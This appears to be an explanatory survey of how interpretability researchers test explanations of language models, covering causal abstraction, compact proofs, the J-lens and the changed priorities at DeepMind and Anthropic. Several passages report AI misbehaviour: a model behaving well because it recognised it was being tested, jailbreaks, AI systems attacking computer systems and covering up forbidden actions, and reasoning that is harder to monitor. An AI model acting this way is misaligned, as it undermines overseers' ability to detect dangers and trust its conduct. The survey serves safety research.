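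The retest also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent of the active neurons, which leaves out one expert that the model uses for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we count that expert, their method keeps about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among its experts. The researchers have not yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model.

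This evidence makes it less likely that describing each neuron would be enough, though it doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if every description were right, an account of one token that involved 286,000 neurons would be as hard to follow as a transistor-by-transistor account of the game-playing microprocessor.

A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons than the whole prediction does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports some behaviours that depend on only a few. For behaviours that depend on many neurons, researchers would have to group the neurons into larger components whose jobs they can describe, as engineers did with the chip's transistors.

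## How to test an explanation, and how much explanation is needed

Grouping a model's neurons into larger components gives a simpler description of what the model does. The description may sound convincing and still be wrong, so researchers need ways to check it against the model. They disagree about how much of the model a description must cover to be useful.

### Swapping a value inside a network

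One common test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Under this theory, a simple algorithm explains a network if changing a value inside the network affects the output in the same way as changing the matching value in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it does so in two steps:

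1. s = x + y
2. output = s + z

For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, s is 3 and the output is 7. For 5, 3 and 1, s is 8 and the output is 9. We run the network on 1, 2 and 4 again, but replace the value we think is s with the corresponding value from the second run. If we are right about the algorithm, the output should be 8 + 4 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If the output stays at 7, the network doesn't use that value. The three-digit adder described earlier would fail in this way, because the unit that holds the sum of its first two digits has an output weight of zero.

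Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm describes the network exactly if the match rate is 100 percent, and only approximately if it is lower.

The swap is harder to make when a network spreads s across several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds n1 = 2s + z, another holds n2 = s − 2z, and the output is (3n1 − n2)/5, which equals s + z. The neurons hold 10 and −5 in the first run and 17 and 6 in the second. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives an output of 11.2, and copying only the second neuron's value gives 4.8. To change s from 3 to 8 and leave z at 4, we have to set the neurons to 20 and 0, which gives 12.

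Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts the neurons' values into the algorithm's variables and back. The map in this example is linear, since s is the weighted sum (2n1 + n2)/5. For a real network, nobody knows the map in advance, so researchers train one so that the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts.

### Swaps that should change nothing

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a related test called causal scrubbing. It replaces values inside the model with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. If our adder uses only the sum of x and y, we can replace its value for s in the run on 1, 2 and 4 with the value from any run where x + y = 3, such as 0, 3 and 9. The output should still be 7. Parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation can take their values from random inputs. Researchers make many such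 replacements at once and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the explanation leaves out something important, performance drops.

A very cautious explanation can pass this test without being useful. If someone claims that every detail of the input matters, nothing can be replaced, so performance can't drop, but they haven't explained anything. A good test should also consider how simple an explanation is.

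### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure accuracy and simplicity together. The aim is to prove that a model gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Running the model on every possible input proves this without any understanding of how it works, but the proof is enormous. Someone who knows how the model works can write a shorter proof by skipping most of the cases.

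Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92 percent of the time. The researchers found that the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. If the input contains 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 47, so the layer nearly always copies the largest number.

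They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Check the model's three pathways separately | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

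The last column gives the paper's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. Knowing only that the model consists of separate pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The fuller explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70 percent.

The models are as accurate as before, so the fall must come from the proof. The account of attention and copying is slightly off, and a proof must use the worst case for anything the account doesn't explain. Suppose that 100 unexplained influences each move an answer's score up or down by 1. If their directions are effectively random, they will typically shift the score by around 10 in total. But a proof that can't rule out all 100 pointing the same way must allow for a shift of 100. If the right answer leads by 50,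 the model will almost always choose it, but the proof can't guarantee that it will.

Gross and colleagues consider these leftover errors a key obstacle because they compound from one component to the next. The method seems unlikely to work on a large language model unless someone finds a way around them. For small models, it is probably the most demanding test available. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it partly because researchers can use it to grade a mechanistic explanation regardless of how they arrived at it.

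### Tests that almost any network can pass

Interchange interventions work on much larger models, but researchers can make them too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm matches any network that does the task. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every possible output.

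This is because, if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. Passing the test then shows only that the map can compute the answer, which tells us nothing about the network.

This also happens in practice. The researchers tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal value, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, even though they can't do the task.

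Linear maps were much less prone to false matches. On a Pythia model with 410 million weights, they came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. Even so, they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so a linear map can apparently perform some of the computation too. Testing on unfamiliar data also helps. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from its training data.

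Researchers had a similar argument about probes years ago, because a powerful enough probe can compute a concept that the network never computed. They didn't settle it, and Sutter and colleagues don't claim to have settled this one. Requiring linear maps would rule out most false matches, but it would also miss anything a network represents in a non-linear way. It seems reasonable to take a match seriously if the map is simple and the test inputs are new, and to give it little weight otherwise. A compact proof should be less vulnerable to false matches, since any computation done by a complicated map would make the proof longer.

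An explanation that genuinely matches a network may not be the only correct one. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match the same network.

### Ruling out what nobody has seen

The best argument for trying to explain a whole model is safety. A partial explanation can show that a model contains something dangerous, but it can't rule that out, because the danger may be in a part that nobody has examined.

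Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies this to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into revealing what it is supposed to withhold. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works, and the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. He argues that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that people don't use AI in some high-stakes settings because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour.

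One reply is that a rough account is often enough. Researchers developed a treatment for sickle-cell disease by learning what one gene does, and the simulated minimal cell grows and divides even though dozens of its genes have no known function. Fixing a particular fault requires understanding only the parts involved, which may be a small share of the system.

Another reply is that nobody will get the guarantee anyway. Neel Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field's original goal is probably dead, according to an interview by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In passages quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees.

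The compact proofs support him. Gross and colleagues understood their tiny models very well, but even with the full account they could guarantee only 70 percent accuracy. A complete parts list with good descriptions would be much further from a guarantee.

Amodei's argument is about what a guarantee would require, so this doesn't refute it. If no guarantee is possible, developers will have to rely on evidence that hidden dangers are less likely, and more complete explanations might still provide better evidence.

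### DeepMind stops aiming for completeness

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team says it now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and uses whichever method solves them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well because it recognized them. When the researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being in a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They needed only that direction, not a dictionary of features or a circuit. The zero was clearly misleading, although the 8 percent comes from an altered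 model and may not be the rate at which the original would misbehave outside a test.

The team's disappointment with SAEs, on which it had spent much of 2024, also contributed. It had judged its progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues write that this taught them little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew what a slightly smaller reconstruction error meant in practice. They learned far more from the practical tasks on which SAE probes did worse than linear probes.

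*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to that goal. The paper also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. The team doesn't think others should stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and it can't rule out that this would work with more time and money.

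One commenter on the post thought that researchers who have to say in advance how their work will be useful are unlikely to make fundamental discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their work. Another answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental. A long-standing sceptic of the field welcomed the change but said the failure had been entirely foreseeable.

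*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more specific objection that methods that look inside a model require more resources than those that only use its outputs, yet researchers compare both on the same tasks. It argues that the work that scores well will survive, and that this work may not produce understanding.

There is a real risk that a team that goes only by detection scores will settle for linear probes and have no reason to look further. But a proxy task can also test understanding. For example, predicting what happens when someone swaps a value inside the model is an objective task, and a probe that only detects a concept would often fail it. How well the pragmatic approach works will depend heavily on which tasks people pick.

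### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which built the largest dictionaries and the attribution graphs, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

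One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, someone will have to examine their internal computations.

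The team also has to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was considering when it acted. They can't wait for a complete account of the model, and they probably don't need one.

### The Jacobian lens

The team had already published one of these higher-level descriptions in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to read the output of single neurons. It translates the activations in the middle of a model into words that the model is inclined to say, either now or later in the text. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output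 of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The method has three steps:

1. For a middle layer, work out how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream would change each number at the final layer, for the same token and for later ones.
2. Average these effects over a thousand varied prompts to get one table, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply a new activation vector h by J, then apply the model's usual last step, U, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

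Leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is

token scores = U · J · h

Averaging across prompts separates a concept from its use on one occasion. On a question about legs, the activations for "spider" may push the model towards saying "8". On most other prompts they don't do this, but they do make the model more likely to say "spider", so that effect remains after averaging.

Each token's score is a weighted sum of activations, like the score of a linear probe. The weights come from the effects of activations on the model's output, so the lens needs no labeled examples and is less likely to pick up information that the model never uses, as the birth-year probe did.

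Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was prominent in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

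The swap might have worked only because the "spider" direction contained a bit of "8" and the "ant" direction a bit of "6", in which case the researchers would have been swapping the answers. To check, they swapped the answers directly, which took effect in later layers than the spider swap did. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

The same swap can also affect several different calculations. In one of the best cases, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to China's. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked worst for numbers, perhaps because the model represents them in a form that the lens misses.

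### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens typically captures about 25 active token directions at once, which together account for at most 10 percent of the variance in a model's activations. But this small part matters a great deal for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for intermediate steps that the model did not write out, without using the lens, and split each direction into the part that the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, did so in 28 percent. That fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the captured part in later layers.

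An explanation can therefore omit 90 percent of the activity and still include most of what matters for a certain kind of reasoning, while missing nearly everything that matters for other tasks. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" inside the model with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it doesn't need the concept that the lens detects to keep writing in Spanish.

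The researchers found the same division when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token. The model classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions across enough layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the captured part to a "global workspace". In the neuroscientific theory of that name, a small share of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once, and we can report it and reason with it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how close the similarity is. The lens was built to find reportable concepts, so it's more surprising that the model reasons with them than that it can report them.

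The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it has no entry for many concepts that take several words, and its output in the first third of the layers is mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, warns against equating what the lens captures with the model's actual workspace. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the older logit lens, which leaves out J and applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than Claude, so this isn't strong evidence against the results on Claude, but the J-lens may not work on every model.

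For safety work, the lens seems most useful for finding leads to investigate. It showed one model recognizing suspicious search results as an attempt to slip it instructions, and it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was in a test. Even when no worrying words appear, the model may be doing something worrying in the 90 percent that the lens doesn't read.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

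In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a method that describes activations in ordinary prose. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original. Because the text takes the place of an SAE's code, there is no need to label millions of latents.

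The descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the model represents, and they grew more informative during training. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, and SAEs have shown that a method can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong parts. The first model could also include a detail that usually accompanies the others, even if the activation doesn't contain it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the method for this, and for not showing which part of the activation led to which part of the text. One way to check a description is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

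### Who still wants to explain everything

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers giving up on finding a single technique that would explain everything, but many people still aim for a complete explanation. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work toward this, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. These estimates are rough, and some people are counted in both.

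The researchers listed under reverse engineering include Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who take a model's weights apart; Gao, who trains models with few connections; and Geiger, who developed causal abstraction. Bushnaq sees the failure of SAEs as a reason to look for better parts.

Cammarata is optimistic because he thinks researchers can study neurons directly, with AI agents running experiments on them at a scale that people never could. He believes this already works for models with up to trillions of parameters. AI labour weakens the argument that a complete account would take too much work. It helps less with checking the account, which still depends on tests that a wrong explanation would fail.

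Work on neurons can also be useful long before it is complete. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appear to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and studying the neurons helped to show how. A proxy task that only counted correct answers would not have revealed this, because the models did worse on questions about the hazardous knowledge after the training. Shone and Dunlap found it without explaining the rest of the model.
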